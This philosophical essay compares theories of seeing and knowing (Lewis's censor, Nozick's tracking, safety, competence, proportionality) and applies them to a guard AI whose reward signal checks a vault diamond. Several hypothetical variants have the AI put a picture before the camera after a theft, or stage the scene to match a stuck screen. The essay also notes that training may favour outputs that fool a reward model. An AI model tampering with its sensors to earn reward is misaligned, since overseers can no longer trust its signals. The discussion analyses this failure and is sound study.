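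Lewis kept his verdict that the victim doesn't see, but he had to add three secondary considerations to support it. One is whether the mechanism is normal. Another is how likely the actual scene was to cause a matching experience, given that the result may depend partly on chance. The third, which he credited to John Bigelow, is the *island effect*. The actual scene may be a small island of success, meaning that similar scenes would not have produced a matching experience and any others that would have are very different from it. Had the wizard worn a different hat, the random hallucination would almost certainly not have matched the scene.

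Lewis thought that each of these considerations could strengthen or weaken a doubtful case of seeing, but that only all three together, each at its most extreme, could turn a clear case of seeing into a clear case of not seeing. The wizard example is such a case, since the mechanism is abnormal, the chance of a match is tiny, and slightly different scenes would not have produced matching experiences.

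This rescue makes the mechanism matter a little, although Lewis had argued that it doesn't matter. An alternative is to use the island effect alone and require success across the scenes most similar to the actual one. That would exclude the wizard's victim without mentioning mechanisms, but it may be too strict for the hypnotised trader in a market full of Martians. When no Martian is in view, the trader sees the market well enough, even though a scene with one Martian at the edge would be very similar. Lewis's own view, that being on an island makes a case doubtful without deciding it, fits this example better.

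### The screen

Lewis thought that his condition hardly needed to mention causes. On his theory of causation, if one event would not have happened without another, separate event, then the second is a cause of the first. The causal claim therefore follows from enough statements about what would have happened, provided they are of the right kind. He used another example to explain which kind that is.

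Someone is hallucinating at random, and the state of their brain a few seconds earlier determines each hallucination. A fast computer monitors the brain, predicts the next hallucination, and lights a screen in front of the person's eyes to match it. Suppose the screen shows a horse and the person seems to see a horse. If the screen had shown a ship, would they have seemed to see a ship?

The person does not see, because the screen and the experience are both effects of the earlier brain state. If someone had changed the lights by hand, the person would still have seemed to see a horse. The experience can seem to depend on the screen if we reason by *backtracking*, which means inferring a different cause from a different effect and then following the consequences of that cause forward. A ship on the screen would mean that the computer had predicted a ship, so the earlier brain state would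 have been different and would have caused a hallucination of a ship. This is a good way to work out what the earlier brain state would have been, but it doesn't show that the experience depends on the screen.

Even a perfect correspondence between scene and experience, guaranteed by the laws of nature, would therefore not be enough. This is a difficulty for any test that only measures how well the two go together. Trimmer (2004), in *An information theoretic approach to veridical hallucination*, proposed replacing Lewis's criteria with criteria from information theory, the mathematical study of how much a signal reveals about its source. A common measure in that field is mutual information,

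*I*(*S*; *E*) = *H*(*E*) − *H*(*E* | *S*)

where *H*(*E*) is our uncertainty about the experience, in bits, and *H*(*E* | *S*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the scene. The light meter scores at most one bit, because its electrodes are either on or off, while normal vision scores far more. That agrees with Lewis. But the screen could score as high as normal vision, and the measure is symmetrical, so it would be the same whether the scene controlled the experience or the experience's cause controlled the scene. A test based on it would need a separate condition about causes.

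### The censor

Lewis's last example has caused the most disagreement. A person's eye, natural or prosthetic, is working perfectly, and the scene causes a matching experience in the normal way. But a censor is standing by to make sure that the person has exactly this experience, whatever the scene. The scene already causes that experience, so the censor does nothing. If the scene had been any different, the censor would have caused the same experience by other means. Variant (d) of the vault, where the AI has a picture ready in case of theft, has a similar structure.

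Philosophers call this *causal preemption*, in which one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. There is a case for saying that the person sees, because everything happens as it does in normal vision, and if the scene had been different and the censor had still done nothing, the experience would have been different too.

Lewis disagreed, arguing that the censor does nothing *because* the scene is the right one, so we can't imagine a different scene and keep the censor idle. He added that we don't usually hold such absences fixed when we ask what would have happened, and that normal vision may be full of processes that work only because something else did not interfere. The deciding factor for him was that the person cannot tell one scene from another by sight at all. He therefore classified the case as veridical hallucination, and the match as a lucky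 accident.

Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, called the censor example a clear case of seeing and reported that the great majority of people asked agreed. Le Catt accepted Lewis's other verdicts. In the light meter example, the mechanism that produces the experience is itself insensitive to the details of the scene, whereas the censored person's mechanism is sensitive at every step and would produce matching experiences across a wide range of scenes if nothing interfered.

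Le Catt's argument depends on what happens between the scene and the experience. Suppose the scene is a red apple, and the censor wants the person to have the experience of a red apple. The censor checks the image at the eye. A signal then travels along the optic nerve to the brain, where the censor intervenes if necessary.

| Situation | Scene | Nerve signal | Censor | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
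| What actually happens | red apple | red apple | idle | red apple |
| A different scene | green apple | green apple | intervenes | red apple |
| Same scene, but a different nerve signal | red apple | green apple | idle | green apple |

The last row is the important one. Le Catt followed Lewis in rejecting backtracking, the reasoning that a different nerve signal must have come from a different scene, and that the censor would then have intervened. Instead, we should suppose that everything went as it actually did until just before the nerve signal, which then somehow changed, even if that would break a law of nature. By then the censor has already checked the red apple and decided to do nothing, so the changed signal reaches the brain and causes the experience of a green apple.

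So the nerve signal depends on the scene, and the experience depends on the nerve signal, but the experience doesn't depend on the scene. This can happen because "if A had happened, B would have" and "if B had happened, C would have" don't together imply "if A had happened, C would have". Le Catt called this pattern *stepwise dependence*, and proposed that someone sees if the scene causes matching experience as part of a suitable pattern of ordinary or stepwise dependence.

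The repair also works for more than one censor. If two censors monitor the chain at different points, connecting the scene to the experience may take three steps, with two intermediate stages. The repair requires only that some suitable choice of stages exists. Le Catt declined to give a verdict on infinitely many censors, because nobody should trust their intuitions about a case so unlike anything real.

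The repair also has a more practical limit, because it requires a gap between the point where the censor checks the signal and the point where it would intervene. Le Catt thought this gap would exist if the censor were separate from the mechanism of sight, but there may be no gap if the censor is part of that mechanism. Le Catt said that neither intuition nor the corrected condition then gives a clear answer.

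Bruce Le Catt was Lewis's cat. Retraction Watch's *After 35 years, philosophy journal corrects article…by a cat* reports that Lewis published the criticism of his own paper under the cat's name, that this seems to have been common knowledge in the field, and that the journal eventually corrected the record. Aeon's *Forging Philosophy* (2023) also identifies Lewis as the author and dates the journal's notice to 2017.

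In his 1986 postscript, published under his own name, Lewis denied that the censored person sees. He agreed with Le Catt that stepwise dependence explains why people are inclined to think otherwise, but he insisted that the essential feature of seeing was altogether missing. He conceded only that stepwise dependence might help to decide mixed cases, where a censor would suppress some scenes but not others. The postscript contradicts *Perception as Controlled Hallucination*, which says that Lewis "later granted the point" by writing the Le Catt article. He seems to have written that article as the best objection he could construct, without accepting it.

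Those mixed cases are a reason to side with Le Catt. Lewis agrees that a person sees if a censor would intervene only if a Martian appeared, since this case is just like the hypnotised trader's. But the censor could add lions to its list, then cars, then apples, until the list includes every scene but the actual one. On Lewis's view, the person would gradually stop seeing as the list grew, although the light, the eye and the brain would do exactly the same things throughout. It is hard to believe that the list affects whether someone is seeing *now*, but much easier to believe that it affects whether they have a working ability to see, since an ability is partly a matter of what would happen in other circumstances. Lewis and Le Catt may have been answering different questions, one about seeing and one about the ability to see, and anyone who relies on another person's eyesight has reason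 to ask both.

### Whether the object has to produce the experience

Both of Lewis's conditions explain seeing in terms of what would have happened if things had been different. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* argues that this is the wrong notion of causation for perception. It draws on Ned Hall's distinction between two concepts of causation. On the *difference-making* concept, the effect would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without the cause. On the *production* concept, a physical process, such as a transfer of energy, must connect the cause to its effect.

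The two concepts usually apply to the same cases, but they can differ over absences. If a gardener goes away and a plant dies for lack of water, the gardener's failure to water it made a difference to the plant. But no energy travelled from the gardener to the plant, so the failure wasn't a cause on the production concept. The concepts also differ over some cases of preemption. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, her throw produced the breakage but made no difference to whether the bottle broke.

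The paper adapts Grice's clock to separate the two concepts. In one version, which it also calls Censor, a detector in the shelf registers the clock and delays the brain-stimulating apparatus, so light from the clock causes the woman's experience before the apparatus can. Without a clock, the apparatus would have given her the same experience. It seems obvious that she sees the clock, and energy travels from it to her brain, but the clock appears to make no difference to whether she has the experience.

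In the other version, the detector switches the apparatus off when there is no clock. When there is a clock, the detector does nothing, and the apparatus gives the woman the experience of a clock. Her experience now depends on the clock, but the clock doesn't produce it. The paper argues that she doesn't see the clock, because the only thing added to Grice's original case is a detector that does nothing.

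Neither version refutes Lewis's approach. Le Catt's repair seems to handle the version with the delay. Suppose the light had changed on its way to the woman's eyes, after the detector had delayed the apparatus. Her experience would at first have changed to match, which is stepwise dependence. In the version with the switch, Lewis can agree that she doesn't see. That device distinguishes only a clock from no clock, so it is hardly better than the light meter, and it fails his requirement that many different scenes would produce many different experiences.

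A better test would be a device that guesses the whole scene in detail, with detectors that correct all and only the details it gets wrong. *Predictive processing* theories of the brain describe normal vision in much this way. Higher stages of the visual system predict the signals that lower stages will receive from the eyes. The lower stages send up only the errors, so they send nothing when a prediction is right. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* concludes that if these theories are correct, the object often has no physical connection to the higher stages, and much of what we call seeing is veridical hallucination. The hallucination is "controlled" because the lower stages would have corrected a wrong prediction.

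The paper welcomes this conclusion and notes that supporters of predictive processing already describe perception as controlled hallucination. But the conclusion could equally count against the production theory, since it would be strange if people stopped seeing whenever they guessed correctly and started again when they made a mistake. On Lewis's condition, a brain sees if it corrects its wrong guesses across a huge range of scenes.

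The paper's other argument is about seeing absences. Jean-Paul Sartre described looking for his friend Pierre in a café and seeing that he wasn't there. If making a difference is enough, Sartre also saw the absence of the Duke of Wellington, since his experience would have been different if Wellington had been there. In other settings, a defender of difference-making can say that such absences are real causes that nobody bothers to mention. That reply is less convincing here, because it implies that everyone constantly sees the absence of everybody who isn't in the room. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that making a difference is *all* there is to seeing, but less of a problem for someone who thinks that Sartre saw the café, from which light reached his eyes, and concluded from what he saw that Pierre wasn't in it.

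Elsewhere the paper accepts that causes can work through absences. As Jonathan Schaffer argues, a bullet in the heart kills because oxygenated blood doesn't reach the brain. The paper makes an exception for perception on the grounds that a mind in contact with the world needs a more robust physical connection. Lewis's prosthetic eye makes that exception hard to defend. Its computer might contain exclusive-or gates, which give an output only when exactly one of two inputs arrives, so each output depends partly on the absence of a signal. If the wearer can tell thousands of scenes apart, the number of such gates between the camera and the brain doesn't seem to affect whether they see.

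## Cases from knowledge: true belief by luck and the tracking conditions

Lewis's condition requires many different responses to many different scenes, so it suits a rich experience like the one a good prosthetic eye provides. The guard AI's reward has only two values, so it can't meet that condition, but a reward of 1 that appears when and only when the diamond is safe seems good enough. The reward is more like a belief, which concerns a single claim and is either true or false. Philosophers have argued for decades about what turns a true belief into knowledge, but they mostly agree that a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge.

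### Justified beliefs that are true by luck

*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) argues against the view that people know something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. In one of its two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket without realising it. His conclusion is true and he has good evidence for it, but he doesn't know it, because the coins that make it true are not the ones he counted.

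Bertrand Russell had published a simpler case in 1948, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* retells. Someone looks at a clock and correctly concludes that it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The stale picture in variant (c) of the vault case is like the stopped clock.

One early repair was to require that the belief not rest on any false step. Smith reasoned from the false belief that Jones would get the job, so this requirement excludes his case. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes a man who looks at a field and believes there is a dog in it. He is looking at a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by sight, but a real dog is hidden a few feet away. Arguably he just looked and inferred nothing, so his belief rests on no false step, but it is still true by luck.

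### A causal link to the fact

In 1967 Alvin Goldman proposed that knowledge requires a causal connection between the belief and the fact. This explains why Smith's true belief isn't knowledge, because the coins in his own pocket did not help cause it.

A person can know a fact that did not cause their belief, if the belief and the fact have a common cause. In an example from *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Mary learns that Mr Havit owns a Ford. His past ownership produced her evidence and is also part of why he owns the car now. The condition for seeing is stricter, since a common cause was what stopped the person in front of Lewis's computer-controlled screen from seeing it.

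A causal link isn't enough for knowledge, however. McDonnell's *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* describes Steve, who is in Japan and finds a newspaper that has fallen from a vendor's stand. The headline announces an earthquake in Japan, so Steve believes that there has been one recently. He is right, but the newspaper is thirty years old, and today's earthquake shook it off the stand. The earthquake therefore caused Steve's true belief, but he doesn't know that there has been a recent earthquake, because the headline is about an earlier one. McDonnell heard the case from John Preston, who took it from unpublished work by Michelle Forster from around 1995.

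Goldman's theory thus has the same gap as Davidson's theory of action, because it doesn't say which causal routes are the right ones.

### Nozick's two conditions

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of work he published in 1981, replaced the causal link with claims about what the person would have believed. Write B(*p*) for "the person believes *p*", and *A* □→ *C* for "if *A* were true, *C* would be true". The person knows *p* if and only if:

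1. *p* is true.
2. B(*p*)
3. not-*p* □→ not-B(*p*)
4. *p* □→ B(*p*)

Condition 3 is *sensitivity*, and condition 4 is *adherence*. When both hold, the belief *tracks* the truth. Sensitivity covers only the situations that would arise if *p* were false, which are roughly the ones most like the actual situation, not every imaginable situation in which *p* is false. Adherence requires more than that *p* is true and the person believes it, because Nozick also meant it to cover nearby situations in which *p* is true and other details differ.

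The stopped clock fails sensitivity. If it had been a few minutes past noon, the person would still have believed that it was noon. Other cases need adherence to rule them out. Nozick imagined a man floating in a tank while scientists stimulate his brain to give him beliefs, including the belief that he is floating in a tank. If he weren't in the tank, he wouldn't believe it, so his belief is sensitive. It fails adherence because the scientists could easily have given him some other belief while he floated there. Gilbert Harman's case of the dictator also fails adherence. Newspapers correctly report that a dictator has died, then print a false denial that convinces everyone except one person who happens not to see it. That person's belief is true, but they would have given it up if they had seen the denial.

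Nozick found that he had to add something about how the person forms the belief. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he had been ill, her family would have told her that he was well to spare her distress, so she would have believed it anyway. She obviously knows that he is well, but her belief fails sensitivity. Nozick therefore held the method *M* fixed:

3. If *p* were false and the person used *M* to decide whether *p*, they would not believe *p* through *M*.
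4. If *p* were true and the person used *M* to decide whether *p*, they would believe *p* through *M*.

If the boy were ill and his grandmother looked at him, she would see that he was ill. Her family's lie would have given her the belief by another method, so it no longer matters.

The change also handles the case of Steve's newspaper, which would otherwise be a problem for Nozick. Without today's earthquake, the paper would have stayed on the stand and Steve would have formed no belief about earthquakes, so his belief meets the original sensitivity condition. It fails the revised one, because if there had been no earthquake and Steve had read that paper anyway, he would still have believed its headline.

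Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, notes that the grandmother's case is one of preemption, like Lewis's censor, and argues that holding the method fixed only postpones the difficulty. Suppose that if the boy were ill, he would sit reading, and his grandmother would look at him and think he was merely absorbed in his book. She is now using the same method in both situations, and her belief is insensitive again. We could narrow the method to watching him run around. But if he were ill, he might still run, only sluggishly, and she would think he was getting fat. If we narrow the method further, to watching him run at his actual speed, it determines her evidence, and no change in his health could affect what she believes.

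Barrington points out that Lewis's theory of causation avoids this by using chains of dependence, like Le Catt's stepwise dependence. The boy's health affects what she sees, and what she sees affects what she believes. Nozick's conditions compare only the two ends of the chain, so whether they avoid the problem depends on how the method is described. There is no agreed rule for how broad that description should be, which philosophers call the *generality problem*.

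### Red barns

A case that Goldman made famous in 1976 has become a standard test for theories of knowledge. Henry is driving through a county full of fake barns, painted fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. By chance he looks at the one real barn and believes that it is a barn. The barn causes his belief in the normal way, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, since he would have believed the same of any of the fakes. Nozick agreed, because if the barn had not been there, a fake might have been there instead, and Henry would have been fooled.

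Saul Kripke added that the barn is red, and that nobody in the county can build a red fake. Henry would not have believed there was a red barn in front of him if there had not been one. On Nozick's conditions, he therefore knows that there is a red barn but doesn't know that there is a barn, which sounds absurd.

Adams and Clarke, in *Toward Saving Nozick from Kripke*, reply that Kripke forgot to hold the method fixed. Henry forms both beliefs from the look of a red barn, and no fake could have given him that look, so both beliefs are knowledge. They anticipate the objection that this method is too narrow to take seriously, and answer with the example of the stickleback, a fish that recognises its rivals in the mating season by a red spot.

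Baumann, in *Nozick's defense of closure*, thinks the argument has reached an impasse. Nozick's defenders can describe the method so that Henry knows, and his critics so that he doesn't, but neither side can justify its description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the natural judgement is that Henry's two beliefs fall short of knowledge in the same way. Adams and Clarke's reply also conflicts with this judgement, because it makes Nozick's theory consistent by counting both beliefs as knowledge, although Henry has no idea that the colour matters.

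### Closure and the tank

Kripke's case is an example of a more general objection. Knowledge seems to be *closed under known implication*: someone who knows *p*, and knows that *p* implies *q*, can come to know *q* by working it out. Nozick's conditions break this rule, as he pointed out. He was sitting in Jerusalem as he wrote. If he hadn't been, he would have been standing up, or in a nearby town, and he would have known it. But if he had been floating in a tank near Alpha Centauri, with scientists feeding him the experience of sitting in Jerusalem, he would still have believed that he was not in a tank. So by his conditions, he knew that he was sitting in Jerusalem, which implies that he was not in that tank, but he didn't know that he was not in it.

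Nozick considered this a strength because it explains why we feel that we can't rule out the tank, yet doesn't imply that we know nothing. Most philosophers have considered it a reason to reject sensitivity. Keith DeRose called the results "abominable conjunctions", such as the claim that George knows he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon.

Baumann replies that the alternatives look no better, since we would either dismiss the sceptic suspiciously easily or give in. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* tries to keep both tracking and closure by applying the tracking condition to the reasons for a belief instead of the belief itself. On this account, a true belief is knowledge if the person holds it for reasons they would not have had if it were false.

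Failure of closure is much less shocking in an instrument than in a person. The vault camera can distinguish a diamond from an empty pedestal but not from a good picture of a diamond. We wouldn't call the camera incoherent for this, even though a diamond on the pedestal implies that there isn't merely a picture of one. So when we test a signal against one way of going wrong, we learn little about the others.

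### What we know by induction

Much of what we know concerns things that haven't affected us, such as future events. Someone who sees lightning nearby knows that thunder is coming. Lewis banned backtracking, which here would mean reasoning that without thunder there would have been no lightning either. If we follow him, we keep the lightning and remove only the thunder, so the person would still have believed that thunder was coming, and the belief is insensitive. Barrington concludes that Nozick has to allow backtracking in this case.

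Even that is not always enough. In Barrington's example, an official orders the bombing of a country, confirms that the bomb has destroyed everything there, and concludes that his friend Frank, who was in the country, is dead. Unknown to anyone, the one way to survive is to stand on one's head at the moment of impact, covered in tin foil, with a mouth full of tomato juice, humming the birthday song. If Frank were alive, it would be because he happened to be doing this, since a world where he did so differs less from ours than one where the whole country still exists. The official would still believe that Frank was dead, so on Nozick's conditions the official doesn't know it.

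A defender of Nozick could compare the official to someone with a lottery ticket. Most people hesitate to say they know their ticket will lose, however long the odds, and perhaps the official likewise knows only that Frank is almost certainly dead. But this reply would also apply to many ordinary predictions that we do say we know to be true.

### Safety

In 1999 Sosa proposed turning Nozick's third condition around. *Sensitivity* is not-*p* □→ not-B(*p*), and *safety* is

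B(*p*) □→ *p*

or, less formally, in all the nearby situations where the person believes *p* in the same way, *p* is true. In elementary logic, "if A then C" and "if not C then not A" are equivalent. Claims about what would have happened don't follow this rule, as Lewis showed with a party. It can be true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but false that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away too, because Boris would have been happy to go without her.

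A belief can therefore meet one condition and fail the other, as two examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. My belief that I am not a brain in a vat is insensitive, because I would still hold it if I were one. But it is safe if I could not easily have been one, because it is then true in every nearby situation. Much of safety's appeal is that it allows people to know both that they have hands and that they are not handless brains.

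In the other example, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to read 38°C correctly. In the nearest situation where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. But it isn't safe, because in other nearby situations she reads the thermometer and gets a wrong answer.

Safety has its own counterexamples. Juan Comesaña imagines a Halloween party whose host asks Judy to give every guest the same directions, but will move the party if she sees Michael. One guest nearly comes dressed as Michael but changes his mind. Judy's directions give him a true belief, and he seems to know where the party is. But he could easily have been wrong, because the host would have moved the party if he had worn the costume. A defender of safety can reply that the situation in which he wears it isn't near enough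 to matter, but then has to say what "near" means.

Safety theorists disagree about how much error in nearby situations is compatible with knowledge. Duncan Pritchard allows a few errors in situations that are only fairly near, while Timothy Williamson allows none in any near situation. Williamson also thinks that we may have to decide whether someone knows before we can decide which situations are near. This isn't a problem for his account, because he doesn't offer safety as part of a definition of knowledge. But it would be a serious limitation for an engineer who wanted to use safety as a test, because the engineer would need a list of relevant situations before starting.

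The tracking conditions need a further adjustment for mathematics. Suppose I toss a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 is 714 or some false answer, and the coin picks 714. Because that answer is true in every possible situation, my belief is safe by Sosa's formula, and sensitivity provides no test of it. Williamson and Pritchard solve this by also considering the other claims I could have ended up believing by the same method. If the coin had landed the other way, I would have believed the false answer, so my belief no longer counts as safe.

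### Tracking with probabilities

Sherrilyn Roush revived tracking in 2005 by replacing Nozick's counterfactuals with conditional probabilities. In outline, her conditions are

P(not-B(*p*) | not-*p*) > *s*

P(B(*p*) | *p*) > *t*

where *s* and *t* are thresholds close to 1. The first corresponds to sensitivity and the second to adherence. Roush also allows a person to gain knowledge by competent inference from something they already know, even if the new belief doesn't track the truth. As Baumann reports, this makes tracking sufficient for knowledge but not necessary. Closure is then no longer a problem, and Henry can infer that there is a barn from his knowledge that there is a red one. Baumann adds that this is no longer Nozick's pure tracking theory.

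Probabilities also seem to help with Frank. Nozick's version depends only on the most similar situations in which Frank is alive, but a probability covers all of them, weighted by how likely they are. It was far more likely that the order to drop the bomb would never come than that Frank would be upside down in tin foil with a mouthful of tomato juice. So if Frank were alive, the official would probably not believe that he was dead. This answer depends on letting the order vary, so Roush has to say what we may vary, much as Nozick had to say what counts as a method.

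The probabilistic form makes the contrast with safety easy to calculate. Suppose that 2% of patients have a disease, and that a test gives the right answer for 95% of the ill and 95% of the healthy. Of 1,000 patients, 20 are ill and 19 of them test positive, but so do 49 of the 980 healthy patients. Someone who believes every positive result scores 95% on both tracking conditions. But only 19 of the 68 positive results, about 28%, are correct, so the belief that a given patient is ill is far from safe. The tracking figures describe the test, while the 28% also depends on how common the disease is.

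A test can also be right about most patients and have zero sensitivity. If 2% of patients are ill, a test that declares everyone healthy is right about 98% of patients, but it would declare every ill patient healthy too.

### Competence

Sosa later stopped relying on safety and developed the view that knowledge is success through competence. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. The shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows skill, and *apt* if it hits because of the skill. Suppose a gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit, but not apt. Similarly, Smith and the man who saw the robot dog believe something true, but not because of their competence.

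The fake-barn case is a harder test. Henry has good eyesight, the light is good, and he is looking at a real barn, so he seems to get it right because he is good at recognising barns. Sosa accepts that Henry has *animal knowledge*, but says he lacks the *reflective knowledge* that would come from a competent grasp of his own reliability. Henry could easily have been wrong, because there are fakes down the road, but his success can still be due to skill, just as an archer's shot can be skilful even if a gust might easily have spoiled it.

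Those who insist that Henry doesn't know can reply that competence depends on location, so nobody has the skill of recognising barns by sight while in that county. This reply is reasonable, but it brings back the generality problem because we now have to decide how large an area counts, and Henry is competent if only the field in front of him counts.

The dispute resembles those over the censor and variant (d) of the vault, since in each case the actual route is normal and the threat comes from what might have happened. Competence, like stepwise dependence, favours calling the reward in (d) genuine, but safety counts against it if a theft could easily have succeeded.

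### Zagzebski's recipe

In 1994 Linda Zagzebski argued that one kind of repair to the old definition would never work. Suppose that someone adds a condition *X* to justified true belief, and that a false belief could be justified and also meet *X*. She gave a recipe for a counterexample:

1. Start with a justified belief that meets *X* but is false.
2. Change the case so that the belief is true by luck.

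The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with one of Zagzebski's examples, where *X* is the condition that the person's faculties are working properly in a suitable environment. Mary, who has excellent eyesight, looks into the living room and believes that her husband is sitting there, but she is looking at his brother, who closely resembles him. If her husband is also in the room, unnoticed, her belief is true, but she still doesn't know it.

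*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) retells another of Zagzebski's cases, in which a conscientious judge follows an impeccable procedure but has the bad luck to convict an innocent man because someone has fabricated the evidence. By good luck, someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man.

The recipe works against any condition that a false belief can satisfy, including a requirement that the method be reliable, so long as reliable methods sometimes fail. It doesn't work directly against sensitivity or safety, because a false belief can't satisfy either one. Someone with a false belief already believes something when it is false, and both conditions rule that out. There are other counterexamples to these conditions, such as the red barn case.

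Nobody seems to have applied the recipe to reward, but doing so is easy. Suppose the vault's designers certify a reward as genuine if the camera, cables and program all pass inspection. In variant (b), where the diamond is gone and the camera is filming a picture, all three pass. Now suppose the thief returns the diamond before morning and puts it behind the picture. The reward still passes inspection and is now correct, but only by luck. The same kind of case can be built for any inspection that a wrong reward can pass.

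### A reliable model with the wrong reasons

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) applies these ideas to artificial systems. Its main example, from research by DeGrave and colleagues, is a model that detects Covid-19 in chest x-rays. The model's developers took the x-rays of healthy patients from one collection and those of infected patients from another, and the model scored very well in testing. But it had learned, in part, to tell the two collections apart by features such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders.

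Many philosophers of computing think that if such a model were nevertheless reliable in practice, that would be enough to justify trusting it. Vandenburgh argues that its users would have justified true beliefs without knowledge, because a diagnosis based on how the patient was standing is correct only by luck. Luck is part of the x-ray model's method itself, whereas the person in Russell's case used a good method, reading a clock, and was unlucky to find a broken one.

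Vandenburgh compares this to a well-known legal puzzle. If the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in a city, a court that blames it for every bus accident will usually be right, but the company's market share has no bearing on who caused a particular crash. Most people think a court would need better evidence before punishing anyone. By the same reasoning, Vandenburgh holds that we should inquire further before acting on a model's output, unless we are in a position to know it is correct.

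Researchers can test whether a model's correct answers are safe. DeGrave and colleagues made artificial images that combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from images of infected patients, and the model did worse on them. A similar test for a model that recognises gulls partly by the water behind them is to replace the gull in a picture with a warbler and keep the water. If the model still labels the picture "gull", its correct answer about the original was unsafe.

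Using an irrelevant feature doesn't always make an answer unsafe. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant input *y*, which is 0 or 1 too, and calculates

*z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*

The model answers 1 if *z* is greater than 0.5. When *x* is 0, *z* is 0, and when *x* is 1, *z* is either 1 or 1.3. The irrelevant input can change *z*, but it never changes the answer. So a tool that shows which inputs a model uses can give reason to suspect a problem without proving that there is one.

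Whether a diagnosis is safe also depends on the surroundings. A model that mistakes SARS for Covid may give safe diagnoses in a hospital that rarely sees SARS. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS. Vandenburgh compares this to Henry among the fake barns. The model would fare better on Sosa's view if it had identified the signs of Covid competently, but safety is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to rely on the next diagnosis.

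Vandenburgh requires a model to resist only the tricks that someone is likely to attempt where it is in use, since people don't resist every possible trick either. A zoo could fool its visitors by painting mules to look like zebras, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that the animals they see are zebras. It is hard to make the same allowance for a reward model, because its inputs come from the system it is scoring. If outputs that fool the reward model score as well as good ones and are easier to produce, training may well lead the system to produce them.

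## The tests compared on one reward signal

Philosophers have mostly dealt with deviant causal chains in action, perception and knowledge separately. McDonnell argues that in all three fields, the chains are deviant because the supposed cause is out of proportion to its effect. If that is right, a single test might replace the others, and the vault is a good case for comparing them.

### Too much detail or too little

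The idea comes from an example Stephen Yablo published in 1992. A trainer has taught Sophie, a pigeon, to peck only at red things. Someone shows her a scarlet triangle, and she pecks. If we say she pecked because the triangle was scarlet, we wrongly suggest that a crimson one would have failed, and if we say she pecked because it was coloured, we wrongly suggest that a blue one would have worked. The triangle's redness is the *proportional* cause because it has all the detail the peck required and no more. For a second pigeon, Alice, who pecks only at scarlet things, the proportional cause would be the triangle's scarlet colour.

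A survey, *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, gives Yablo's definition, which uses the idea of *screening off*. A cause *c* screens off another cause *d* from an effect *e* if *e* would still have happened had *c* occurred without *d*:

(*c* and not-*d*) □→ *e*

A cause is *enough* for its effect if it screens off every more specific version of itself. It is *required* if no more general version screens it off. A proportional cause is both. Sophie would have pecked at a red triangle that wasn't scarlet, so redness is enough for her peck and scarlet isn't required.

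McDonnell applies this to one case from each field. In Peacocke's perception case, a man who has taken a hallucinogen stands among redwoods with his eyes open. The scent of the trees makes him hallucinate redwoods, and by chance the image matches the scene exactly. Many other arrangements of trees would have given off the same scent, so the arrangement in front of him is too specific to be the cause of his experience. Similarly, any thought of deliberately harming someone would have unnerved Davidson's climber, so the details about the rope are unnecessary. Steve would have formed his belief about an earthquake whatever had knocked the old newspaper off its stand.

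### Whether disproportionate causes are still causes

McDonnell has a doubt about this solution, because if only proportional causes are causes, then drinking hemlock didn't cause Socrates' death, since other poisons would have killed him too. Much of what people ordinarily say about causes would also be false. Perhaps proportionality only makes some true causal claims more informative than others. But then the climber's thought of letting go still caused his grip to loosen, and he is still a counterexample to the causal theory of action. McDonnell avoids this problem by leaving open whether causes must be proportional. A philosopher can require a proportional connection in a theory of acting, seeing or knowing without taking a position on causation in general.

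In a later paper, *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, McDonnell concluded that proportionality concerns explanation. A more proportional cause usually explains the effect better, but a disproportionate cause is still a cause. Weslake had already argued for much the same view in *Proportionality, Contrast and Explanation*. Others still defend the stronger claim. McDonald replies to the main objections in *Strong Proportionality*, and Touborg (2022) suggests in *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events* that defenders can answer one of them by judging proportionality relative to a limited set of events.

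According to *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo thought the scarlet did not cause Sophie's peck. But *Part I* warns against taking him to hold that every cause must be proportional, since he wrote only that the more proportional of two candidate causes is normally preferable.

### Seven variants of the vault

In the first four variants, the screen shows a live view of the diamond (a), a picture that the AI put before the lens after a theft (b), an old picture that a fault keeps on the screen (c), or a live view while the AI has a picture ready in case of theft (d). Three more follow Lewis's examples of the light meter, the prosthetic eye and the screen:

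- (e) A fault makes the system show a stored picture of the diamond whenever anything bright is on the pedestal. Tonight the bright thing is the diamond.
- (f) The designers replace the camera with a heat probe, of the kind jewellers use to recognise diamonds, and it works.
- (g) The screen is stuck on a picture of the diamond, and the AI moves the real diamond to the spot that the picture shows. If the picture had shown an empty pedestal, the AI would have taken the diamond away.

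The reward signal is 1 in all seven variants and is correct in all but (b). Intuitively, the reward is genuine in (a) and (f), doubtful in (d), and not genuine in the rest.

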